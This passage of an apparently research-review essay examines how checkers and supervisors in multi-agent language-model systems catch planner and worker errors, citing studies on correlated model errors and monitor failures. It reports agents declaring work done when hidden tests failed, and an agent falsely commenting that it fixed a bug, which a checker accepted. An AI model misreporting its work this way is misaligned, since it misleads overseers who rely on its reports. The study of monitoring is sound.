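With this fault, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right final answer in 9 of 30 runs (30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 47%). A repeat gave 33%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 got 20% and the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 got 10%. With 30 runs each, these differences could be due to chance. When Chen and colleagues presented the same calculation to Sonnet as a loan application, with roles such as risk analyst and compliance officer, success rose to 40%, perhaps because the business setting made the meaning of the instruction easier to infer.

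Sonnet handled tool failures much better. It recovered from all of them in the arithmetic version, by doing the calculation itself, and from 70% in the loan version. It never recovered when the context contained false information, when two results conflicted or when the chain acted too early. Retrying didn't help because these faults were still there on the next attempt.

The 30% is a rate of successful guesses, though. OrchestraBench used one agent to simulate the whole chain, with no separate checker, and counted only right answers. The agent might have guessed correctly without noticing that the instruction was unclear, or it might have noticed and still guessed wrong. An unclear instruction is also easier to suspect than a clear but wrong one.

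Chen and colleagues also tested what an agent needs to repair faults that produce no error message. An agent told to look for anomalies and correct them recovered in 67% of cases when it also had a trusted value from the step before the fault. Without that value, it recovered in 8%, about the same as agents that weren't given the instruction. Most of the improvement came from the trusted value, which gave the agent an independent way to check its work.

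Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared an error that reaches the whole group of agents with one that reaches a single agent. They tested six arrangements of agents, with three Qwen models, on questions that require facts from several documents. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when the error was in the task input that the agents shared, and by about 2 to 4 points when it was in one agent's input.

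A faulty shared input is a reasonable proxy for a planner that sends every agent the same bad brief. If only one agent gets the error, the others still have the correct version and may outweigh it. Yu and colleagues measured how far errors changed the final answers, but not how often an agent recognised one. The shared error also reached more agents, which may explain some of the extra damage.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues came close to testing planner errors in *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of more than 29,000 runs in which they interfered with messages between agents. Their systems included chains of planner, worker, verifier and a final decision-maker. They left the first message, which hands the task to the stack, untouched because losing it could stop the run from starting. They dropped requests to the worker, but altered content only in messages returning observations and evidence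 from the work.

A worker that never gets its request produces nothing, and the system usually detects the failure. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, only 2.3% of the failures after a lost request came without an immediate warning, compared with 76.2% of the failures after an otherwise normal message arrived with part of its evidence missing. In one run, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. A wrong brief is more like a message with missing evidence than a lost request, because it arrives looking normal and the work continues, but the tests did not include wrong briefs.

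Other fault-injection studies have a similar limit. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) inserts faults at the steps where an agent uses a tool. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) covers faults in messages, model calls and tool calls, but leaves those in the overall workflow to future work.

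In *Alpha* (2026), a robot controlled by a language model completed none of 15 manipulation tasks when the planner's output was corrupted, compared with 33 of 60 under the other test conditions. This shows how much damage a bad plan can do, but the experiment measured completed tasks, not detected faults.

No published experiment appears to have given a stack a plausible but wrong plan and counted how often a checker below the planner rejected it.

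## Why are errors lower in the stack easier to catch?

A worker's error is easier to catch because the worker doesn't write the brief that the checker uses as its standard. The checker can compare the worker's result with a brief that the error hasn't affected. When the planner makes an error in the brief, a result that follows the brief has the same error.

In the second run of the sales example, the worker's bad sum did not change the dates in the brief or the monthly figures, so the checker could add the figures again and see the error. In the wrong-quarter run, the dates in the brief were wrong, and the checker had no other dates to compare them with.

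*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models this advantage with *n* workers, each of which does one subtask and gets it wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. A hub receives all the results and detects each error with probability *d*. If the hub corrects the errors it detects, the job fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ. With five workers that each err 10% of the time, 41% of jobs would fail without a hub, and 12% would fail with a hub that detects three errors in four.

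The model leaves out errors by the hub. If the hub is also the planner and misreads 10% of requests without noticing, 21% of jobs fail instead of 12%. Even if the hub caught every worker's error, 10% of jobs would still fail.

### A supervisor that watches the worker

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how much damage a supervisor can prevent by watching a worker. The workers were small language models doing office jobs for a simulated online retailer, such as paying customers what they were owed for late deliveries. To get the amount right, a worker had to find the current policy among outdated ones, subtract earlier refunds and notice a memo that changed the promised dates during a strike.

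The supervisor was another language model. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, a cancellation or an email, it received the proposed action and the run so far. It could let the action through or replace it, but it could make only one replacement per run.

Canale and Soulis scored the replacement action by counterfactual replay. They restored the simulated company to its exact state before the worker's action, substituted the supervisor's choice, and let the same worker continue from there. They ran this five times, then did the same with the worker's original action, because a worker sometimes recovers on a second try without help. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

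In one example from a companion test, a worker had sent a customer an email that didn't pass the automatic check. The models saw the whole run and knew that it had failed. Seven of 13 proposed a new email that led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five with the original, so each scored +80 points. Another model changed a refund instead, which reduced success from three in five to none, so it scored −60.

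In the live test, five supervisors each watched 87 runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success, without knowing which were which. Each intervention carried a 5-point penalty to represent the interruption.

| Supervisor | Net score, all 87 runs | Gain on failing runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | +43.5 | 3 of 25 |
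| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 |

The best net score, +29.1, has a 95% confidence interval from 21 to 38. False alarms did almost no harm, since the worker usually finished the job anyway. But the scores depend on the share of runs heading for failure, which was 71% here. If that share were 10%, the best supervisor's net score would be about 4 points at the same rates, and more than 40% of its interventions would be false alarms.

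The stack had no planner, and the workers made all the errors. The task and the company's policies were correct, and the workers couldn't alter them. If a worker skipped a memo, the memo was still there, and the supervisor could make the worker open it. Depending on the supervisor, 41% to 81% of interventions on failing runs made the worker read something.

GPT-6.1 Sol also did better when it was told that a run had failed and was given the whole run. On the same 62 failing runs, it gained 45.2 points this way, but only 30.6 when it monitored them live. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference.

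### Telling a coding agent that its work is wrong

An experiment on coding agents shows how useful a bare report of failure is. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. The agent received each request in a fresh conversation and worked on the code as it stood after the previous request. Hidden tests from the original developers graded every step, but the agent never learned the results.

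On average, the ten models completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains. A chain counted as complete if its final code passed every hidden test. Agents declared a request done when their own tests passed, even if the code was still faulty. The next request then started from that faulty code and failed about twice as often. When the earlier code had passed the hidden tests, agents did only about 1 point worse starting from their own code than from the developers'.

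Cuadron and Gupta then added an outside check. After each failed request, the agent learned only that verification had failed and got one chance to repair the work. Chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points across the ten models and was clearly above zero for seven. Repaired work was as sound a base for the next request as work that had never failed. But the repairs also did some damage, raising the share of chains in which a working test broke by 3 to 9 points.

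Adding detail to the message helped more than repeating it. For two models, repeating the bare message for up to eight rounds raised the share of repaired faults from 30% to between 54% and 59%. Naming the failing tests once worked about as well as repeating the bare message for three rounds.

Cuadron and Gupta also rejected correct work at random to measure the effect of false alarms. The work still passed after about 98% of the needless repairs that followed. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered chain completion by at most 2 points. Rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit of checking, though completion never fell below its level without a checker.

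The hidden tests are an unusually good standard because the agent can't see or rewrite them. Language models reviewed finished code for the same kind of worker error that the tests had caught, but without access to the tests, and were right 53% of the time. Seven of the ten models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

The agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of a missed fault. An agent that writes its own tests partly does the planner's job, because it decides what counts as done. If it misreads the request, it may build the misreading into both the code and the tests. Such misreadings explain only some of the missed faults, though. For nearly every model, the most common fault was breaking something unrelated to the request, which an agent could easily forget to test.

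The experiment can't show whether a checker would notice a faulty request, because the only faults studied were the coding agent's. Language models wrote the specifications from the developers' tests, and models from three families compared them with those tests and rewrote them until all three accepted the text.

### Teams with and without a coordinator

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared team structures across 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and combined the results. Kim and colleagues report that, relative to a single agent, errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams and 4.4 in centralised ones. They credit the orchestrator with intercepting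 errors before they reach the answer.

These factors use the tokens in the transcripts to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, and they are not counts of errors. Kim and colleagues put the number of failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. In their statistical model, the factor had no significant effect on performance after they controlled for other features of coordination.

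One of Kim and colleagues' benchmarks suggests that an orchestrator can hurt performance by assigning unnecessary work. To craft an item in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the material and crafted it. Centralised teams had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, though neither job was needed, and left the crafting to a third. Single agents averaged 56.8% success on the benchmark, compared with 28.2% for centralised teams. Kim and colleagues did not deliberately make agents faulty at either level, so their figures don't separate worker errors from the orchestrator's.

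Each worker in such a team can do its job correctly, so checking the workers wouldn't reveal that the work was divided badly. But independent teams, which had no orchestrator, did even worse, at 17.0%. Kim and colleagues attribute much of the loss to coordination using up a fixed budget.

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made agents faulty either by rewriting an agent's instructions so that it would make subtle errors or by putting errors directly into its messages. They tested six systems on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

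In the main experiment, the faulty agent was always a worker, such as a programmer or a debater. Average scores fell by 5.5 points out of 100 in hierarchical systems, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in linear chains. Hierarchies therefore held up best when a worker was faulty, but the experiment did not test a faulty planner.

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' advantage to the higher agent seeing several versions of an answer from agents doing the same subtask, which has little to do with authority. Only one of those agents was faulty, so a sound version could reach the higher agent without passing through the faulty one. Both linear chains also had a checker, a tester at the end, yet they lost the most.

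One of those chains got outside evidence of errors by running the code through a compiler, a program that rejects code with invalid syntax. The chain's programming score was 76.2 without inserted errors and 75.6 with syntax errors. The score fell to 40.9 when the inserted code was valid but did the wrong thing, which a compiler doesn't check.

A smaller side experiment moved the fault to agents higher in the stack. In Camel, a "user" agent gives instructions and an assistant follows them. In MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, a product manager comes before the engineer.

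| System | Programming score without a fault | Faulty worker | Faulty agent that gives out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 62.2 | 29.3 | 25.3 |
| MetaGPT | 50.0 | 26.8 | 22.0 |

Faulty agents that gave out tasks did 4 to 5 points more damage than faulty workers, but this difference isn't reliable. Huang and colleagues say they rewrote the agents' instructions in this test, yet both faulty-worker scores match those they report elsewhere for errors inserted into messages. The two columns may therefore compare different kinds of fault.

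Huang and colleagues also tested a third system, AgentVerse, on 50 mathematics questions. It got 16% right when rewritten instructions made only the solver faulty. The score fell to 14% when the solver and critic were both faulty, and to 2% when the solver and planner were. When errors were put into messages instead, the corresponding scores were 20%, 14% and 12%, so the results for the critic and the planner differed by a single question. All these tests measured final scores and don't show how often an agent noticed that its instructions were wrong, although they observe that Camel's assistant struggled to recognise bad instructions because its role was to follow them.

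### When the higher checker has nothing independent to use

Suppose the sales worker has the right dates but copies July's sales as 4.0 million instead of 5.0. It adds the months correctly and sends the checker its own table with the total. The checker adds 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0, gets 10.5 million, and passes the result. The checker has a correct brief, but it can't catch this execution error without July's figure from the database.

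A summary can also leave out the fact that would have exposed an error. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much gets lost, based on 16,082 searches by research agents. Agents mentioned a search's result in their next turn 57% of the time when there was only one, and mentioned about 35% of the results when there were ten. If each summary had a 57% chance of keeping a fact, the fact would survive two summaries about a third of the time. Agents may have had good reason to drop many of these results, though, and the data cover search results, not workers' reports to a checker.

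Sometimes the checker has the evidence but believes the worker's account instead. In an example from Huang and colleagues, one agent wrote a faulty function and another spotted the bug. The first agent returned the same faulty line with a comment saying it had corrected the bug, and the second replied that the code looked good. Huang and colleagues report that such comments could mislead all six systems. Verifiers in the 95-run study made a similar mistake when they approved fabricated facts without tracing their source.

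A higher checker can also be given the wrong instructions. Suppose the sales example had a middle manager between the planner and the worker, and the planner told the manager to get sales for April to June. The manager would check the worker's answer against those dates. If the worker happened to find the fiscal calendar and returned 11.5 million for May to July, the manager would reject the figure the director wanted. Its rank would make the outcome worse, because the manager could overrule the only agent with the right answer.

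*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* estimates from 1,012 of the MAST transcripts that about one brief in sixteen goes off-target at each handoff between agents. The estimate depends mainly on two frameworks and doesn't separate badly written briefs from ones that the recipient misunderstood.

A checker can catch a worker's errors without ranking above it. Huang and colleagues tested a programming system whose agents worked in a linear chain and whose coder was faulty. When they let every agent challenge the others' messages, without changing any agent's rank, the score rose from 43.3 to 70.7. Adding an agent that read and corrected all messages raised it to 74.4, and both measures together raised it to 75.0, close to the 76.2 that the system scored without a faulty agent.

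The reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's study did far worse, probably because their task was harder. They judged changes to whole projects, including mistakes that the coding agent's own tests had missed. The faulty coder in the other experiment wrote short functions with errors that researchers had prompted it to make.

Yu and colleagues also used evidence to repair a team without adding an agent above it. They looked for the agent whose work had deteriorated most, beyond what earlier agents' errors could explain. They then used the original question to search for documents and gave the results to that agent, wherever it was in the workflow. With the documents, accuracy was 19 percentage points higher on average, and the team used 16% more tokens.

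## Does a different or stronger model make the checker independent?

A different or stronger model may avoid some of the planner's mistakes, but it gives the checker no new information about the request. Two agents can miss the same error because their models had similar training, so they find the same things difficult and make the same assumptions. Changing the model reduces this dependence. But the agents can also miss an error because they work from the same brief, and a wrong premise in it misleads both of them, however different their training was.

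In the wrong-quarter run, a stronger model from another developer would still see only the planner's dates, so switching to it wouldn't help. Suppose the checker also gets the director's question. If it runs on the same model as the planner, it will probably read "last quarter" as the calendar quarter for the same reason the planner did. A different model might notice that the phrase has two meanings, so switching could help if the two models read such phrases differently. In the factory study, all nine attempts at one task misread the demand in the same way, but every attempt used a model from the same developer, so we can't tell from the study whether another developer's model would have done the same.

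### The chance that both checkers miss an error

Suppose two checkers each miss a share *p* of errors. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the checkers always miss the same errors. The chance that both miss an error is:

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that both checkers would miss an error if their misses were independent. The second is the covariance of their misses, which is how much their tendency to miss the same errors adds to that chance.

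Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent (*r* = 0), 9% of errors get past both, so the second checker catches 70% of what the first one misses. If their misses have a correlation of *r* = 0.6, 21.6% of errors get past both, and the second checker catches only 28% of what the first one misses.

These numbers are invented, but 0.6 is a realistic correlation for some pairs of models. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) compared which of 500 calculation problems each model got right. The correlation was 0.65 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and mostly 0.38 to 0.54 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and each of the other models.

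A stronger second checker can make up for a good deal of correlation. If the first checker misses 30% of errors, the second misses only 10%, and the correlation is 0.4, about 8.5% of errors get past both. That is slightly less than the 9% that would get past two independent checkers that each miss 30%. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the stronger checker, which would miss only 10% by itself.

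The formula can give a misleading result when the checkers read the same brief. In the earlier invented example, 70 of 100 wrong briefs looked ordinary. Suppose both checkers pass all 70, and each misses 30% of the 30 that looked odd.

| Out of 100 wrong briefs (invented numbers) | Same model twice, *r* = 0.6 on the odd briefs | Unrelated models, *r* = 0 on the odd briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Odd-looking briefs that both pass | 6.5 of 30 | 2.7 of 30 |
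| Ordinary-looking briefs that both pass | 70 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Total that both pass | 76.5 | 72.7 |

Using unrelated models prevents failures on about four briefs in 100. Across all 100 briefs, the models' misses would have a correlation of 0.62, entirely because of what the briefs left out.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers had a similar hope long before language models. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, separate teams write the same program from one specification. The system runs all the versions and accepts the majority output. If the versions fail independently, two of three will rarely be wrong on the same input.

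Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether 27 independently written versions of a program failed independently. Ganssle, who edits *The Embedded Muse*, reports that each version went through a million automated tests and that many failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level, but only for the programming problem they used.

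Supporters of the method attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed their work, which tested a single hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. Rejecting that hypothesis doesn't make extra versions useless. Lecture notes from the University of Washington suggest that the benefits of extra versions may add up, instead of multiplying as they would if the failures were independent.

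Part of the dispute was about how much independence engineers can create on purpose. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a process with explicit diversity requirements and rules that isolate the teams from each other. In another set of notes from the University of Washington, the lecturer mentions experiments that did find independence, and attempts to create variety with different specifications and programming languages, but still opposes the method. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

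All 27 programmers worked from the same specification, so an error in it could have gone into every version, and a vote among the versions wouldn't have exposed it. Giving the teams different specifications, as some engineers tried, brings them closer to independence than giving them different programming languages. More experiments may follow soon because, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made extra versions cheap and people have started trying the method again.

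### How similar are the errors of different models?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

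Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. On the first leaderboard, agreement was about 5.5 points higher when either model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, but only 2.2 points higher when both models came from the same company. On the second leaderboard, company and architecture mattered more than accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark the work of other models. When the marker and another model chose the same wrong answer, the marker counted it as correct, which inflated the scores of weaker models. Models from the marker's own company or family often gained the most. In the same way, a checker that shares a planner's misconception would approve the resulting errors.

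Agreement between accurate models is partly inevitable, since two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured similarity as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement allows for each model's accuracy. The measure is 0 for models that agree only as often as independent ones would. It uses the probability that each model gives to every answer, and it treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

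With this measure, Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and its cause is still unclear.

The researchers also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). A judge from another developer might still have this bias, because it might make similar mistakes.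 The result is a correlation, because nobody has found a way to make a model less similar to a judge without also making it less capable.

### Newer models, and some exceptions

Most of the models in those two studies are now old, but recent work finds the same pattern in much stronger ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses, using pairs with a known preferred answer. The table shows their results on 400 pairs.

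| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 93.3% |
| All eleven together | 78% | 0.19 | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges came from different developers, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their errors were more alike than those of the three Gemini models. Adjusting for the difficulty of each pair barely changed the correlation between the strongest judges' errors.

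Strong judges' errors are more correlated, but a pair of strong judges can still let fewer errors through than a pair of small ones, because each strong judge is wrong far less often. With the average accuracies and correlations in the table, the joint-miss formula gives about 5% for two of the strongest judges and 16% for two of the small ones.

That advantage disappeared on a second set of 300 pairs, which concerned the safety of responses. The strongest judges were right on only 71% of these pairs, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. By the formula, two of them would both be wrong about 21% of the time, compared with 19% for two of the small models. A company that picks its checker for high scores on one kind of work may therefore get little protection on another.

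*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar loss in a larger panel. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

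The average correlation between the judges' errors, r, was 0.39. The usual formula for the number of independent votes among *k* judges, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), gives about 2.2 for this panel. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On another set of sentences, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. Some of these errors may occur because the models share an interpretation of an ambiguous sentence that differs from most people's. That would make the result more relevant to a phrase like "last quarter", where the checker needs to know what a person meant.

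Pairwise correlations can also make a large panel look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 provider families on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3%. The size of this gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number, but a user who could always pick the best of the 67 answers would still have failed on those problems.

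Claude and Gemini were an exception to the general pattern in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), with a correlation of only 0.12 on 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. But the Claude and Gemini models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had a correlation of 0.74 in their forecasting errors, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The two studies used different tasks and may have used different versions of the models. Knowing that two models come from different developers is therefore not enough to predict how often they will fail together. Someone would have to measure this on the kind of error in question, and none of these studies measured it on a planner's misreadings.

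### What a stronger or different checker gains

The best reason to use a stronger checker is its broader knowledge. A stronger model is more likely to detect an impossible date, a missing step or a figure that no company in the industry could have reached. It can also compare more of the material it receives. It may flag a brief that a weaker model would treat as ordinary, so the number of ordinary-looking briefs, 70 in the invented example, depends on the checker.

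The most direct evidence of such a gain in an agent stack comes from an experiment by Jiang and colleagues. Teams with GLM-5.1 as planner gained more from GPT-5.4's checks than from GLM-5.1's own. GPT-5.4 was both stronger than GLM-5.1 and a different model, so the result doesn't show which of those two properties mattered. Both checkers were also given the original task, so neither relied on the planner's account of it.

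Different models also do well at choosing among candidate answers. On all seven benchmarks in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a consensus of several models chose better than a single model judging its own candidates. With frontier models on the panel, the gain ranged from 1.7 to 26.7 percentage points. Because the panel also had more judges, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using different models. But Chen found that a varied group of models also beat repeated samples from one model of similar quality, which suggests that variety itself helps.

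A panel that includes weak judges for variety can be less accurate than a smaller panel of strong ones. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation, 0.07 on average, between the errors of frontier models and those of small open-weight models. Adding the five small models to the six frontier ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three strongest judges alone reached 93.3%. They also found that the mixed panel did best on the safety pairs, so a weaker model can be worth including where the strong ones make the same errors.

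The developer's name is a poor guide to this kind of variety. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used data compression to estimate how differently 38 models produce text, then compared their wrong answers on ten other benchmarks. The comparison adjusted for the models' ability and for wrong answers that models in general tend to choose. Agreement on errors beyond chance was 0.167 for the most similar pairs of models and 0.086 for the least similar. The relationship was modest but had the same direction on all ten benchmarks. Tieman and Markou tested only the models, but they argue that engineers should compare whole agents, including their instructions, memory and tools.

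### Different models with the same brief

In all of these tests, the models had the original question, whereas a checker with inherited criteria has only the planner's version. Two studies suggest that what a checker reads can matter more than which model it uses.

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested twelve small models that approved or rejected payments. The models came from four families, and one model from each family read each of three sources of evidence, such as an invoice or the company's own record of the supplier. Some of the evidence was deliberately false. Wrong approvals depended on which source a model had read, not on its family, so models from all four families could make the same mistake after reading the same false record, while those that read another record did not. Four larger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, showed the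 same pattern.

A rule that required approvals based on at least two sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best rule that only counted votes blocked 7.4% and was no safer. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) had already recommended separate observation paths for supervisors, but on conceptual grounds, without an experiment.

These results concern deception, and most planner errors are honest. But an honest mistake in a shared brief also reaches every checker that reads it. Zanolini assumes the payment request is legitimate. A payment that nobody should have requested can match every record, and then checking separate sources doesn't help. The wrong-quarter figure is similar, because a checker that added up April, May and June sales from two separate databases would get 10.5 million both times.

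A model's strength on clean questions is a poor guide to how well it will resist a wrong premise. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found little relationship between models' accuracy with and without errors earlier in the conversation. Even models that were confident at first could go wrong after reading the errors. The paper tested mistakes in earlier turns, not faulty briefs, so the comparison is only approximate.

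The same model can be a useful checker if it gets better input than the agent it checks. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol used a mathematics problem that GPT-4o-mini almost always solved. When the user insisted on a wrong answer, the model answered incorrectly in 62 of 100 attempts. They then asked six more copies of GPT-4o-mini to check each final answer, giving them the problem and the answer but not the user's objection. If fewer than four approved, the system tried again. Only 15.6% of the accepted answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer.

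This result comes from an old model and a single problem, chosen because the model gave in on it. Still, the checkers had the same training as the agent that gave in, and they caught most of its errors because they started with a fresh context and the original problem. Using another developer's model would not have been necessary.

Watts and Sokol also prove that further checks can keep reducing the share of wrong answers as long as checkers approve some good answer more often than any bad one. A wrong brief can make them approve a bad answer more often than any good one. Checkers that have the planner's dates will approve the wrong figure, 10.5 million, more often than the correct 11.5 million, so adding checkers makes the stack more likely to deliver the wrong figure, even if every checker runs on a different model.

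## What must a checker see, and be allowed to do, to catch the planner?

A checker can catch the planner's errors if it can learn what the principal wanted without relying on the planner's account, and if it can pause the work until somebody settles the matter. A checker may be unable to do either, even if its developers describe it as independent.

A checker's information can have four degrees of independence from the planner. The least independent checker starts with a fresh context but uses the planner's criteria. The second also reads the original request. The third writes its own criteria from the request before it sees the plan, and the most independent can ask the principal questions. The table applies these degrees to two faulty briefs from the sales example, one that omits the director's condition that sales be net of returns and one that has the wrong quarter.

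| What the checker has | Brief leaves out returns | Brief has the wrong quarter |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh context and the planner's criteria | Misses it | Misses it |
| The director's message as well | Can see that returns are missing | Can see that "last quarter" is ambiguous |
| Its own criteria, written from the message | Lists returns as a requirement | May write April to June too |
| A question to the director | Can confirm the requirement | Learns that she means May to July |

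The wrong quarter is harder to catch because the director's words could mean either quarter. Unless a document such as the fiscal calendar shows which one she meant, only she can say.

### A fresh context

A checker with a fresh context hasn't read the conversation in which another agent produced the work. *AutoResearch* (2026), from EvoMap's Infinite Evolution Lab, describes a system that turns research ideas into experiments and gives its critic a fresh context so that earlier decisions don't anchor its judgment. The critic gets the hypothesis, the research plan, the experimental records and the evaluation criteria, but not the other agent's reasoning.

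This can work well for execution errors. In one test, the system had to multiply two large matrices within 200 milliseconds, with little numerical error and less than 20% variation between runs. The first attempt was fast and accurate but varied too much, so the system rejected it. It then found that it had been measuring processor time across several threads instead of elapsed time. The corrected time was 3.4 milliseconds.

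The system caught the timing error because its criteria included stability. If the hypothesis had missed the point of the user's research, the critic would have received that hypothesis as part of its instructions. Three reviewers assess each hypothesis earlier, and two must approve it, but they judge whether the idea is sound and testable. An audit of complete runs on an image-search task found 5 issues for AutoResearch and 11 to 27 for four other systems, but it counted issues from the whole process, so it doesn't show what the critic contributed.

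A critic with fresh context would also pass the wrong-quarter result. Fresh context helped in Watts and Sokol's experiment, but those checkers could also see the original problem.

### The original request

Giving the checker the director's message adds a few lines to its input. The checker also needs an instruction to compare the message with the brief, because if it is told only to test the dates and the sum, it may never use the message.

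Replacing the planner's criteria with somebody else's has a different effect. In *VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025), people define each type of agent's role and the criteria for its work. An "Add" agent, for example, must sum the numbers or dates it receives. A small classifier trained on human judgments then predicts whether each result is a failure. It was right about 88% of the time on four sets of mathematics problems.

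These criteria are independent of the planner, but people wrote them for addition in general, not for the director's request, so a correct sum for April to June would satisfy them. Sung and colleagues also removed invalid plans by hand before the test, including plans with faulty instructions, so the 88% is not evidence about planner errors.

Even a checker that has the director's message may let the brief influence how it interprets the message. After seeing "1 April to 30 June", it may take "last quarter" to mean those dates without considering others. To avoid this, the checker can write down what the request requires before it sees the plan.

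### Criteria written before the checker sees the work

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong when language models wrote criteria for judging other agents. The agents browsed websites to do tasks such as finding a product or booking a table. The researchers built a checker, the Universal Verifier, that writes a list of criteria and then uses screenshots and a record of the agent's actions to score the run against them.

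In early versions, the model's criteria included requirements the user hadn't set. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville and then songs by any of the performers. The criteria also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. With criteria limited to the request, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed. Planners can add requirements in the same way, and a checker that applies them will reject good work.

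Early versions were also too lenient when a single model call wrote the criteria and scored the run. The model had already seen what the agent did, so it wrote criteria that the agent could meet. Rosset and colleagues fixed this by having one call write the criteria from the task alone and a later call do the scoring. A checker that reads the plan first could similarly write criteria that the plan satisfies, although the researchers studied agents' actions, not plans.

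The Universal Verifier was tested on 140 runs that people had labelled as successes or failures, and compared with two existing checkers, WebVoyager's evaluator and WebJudge.

| Checker | Model | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% |
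| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% |

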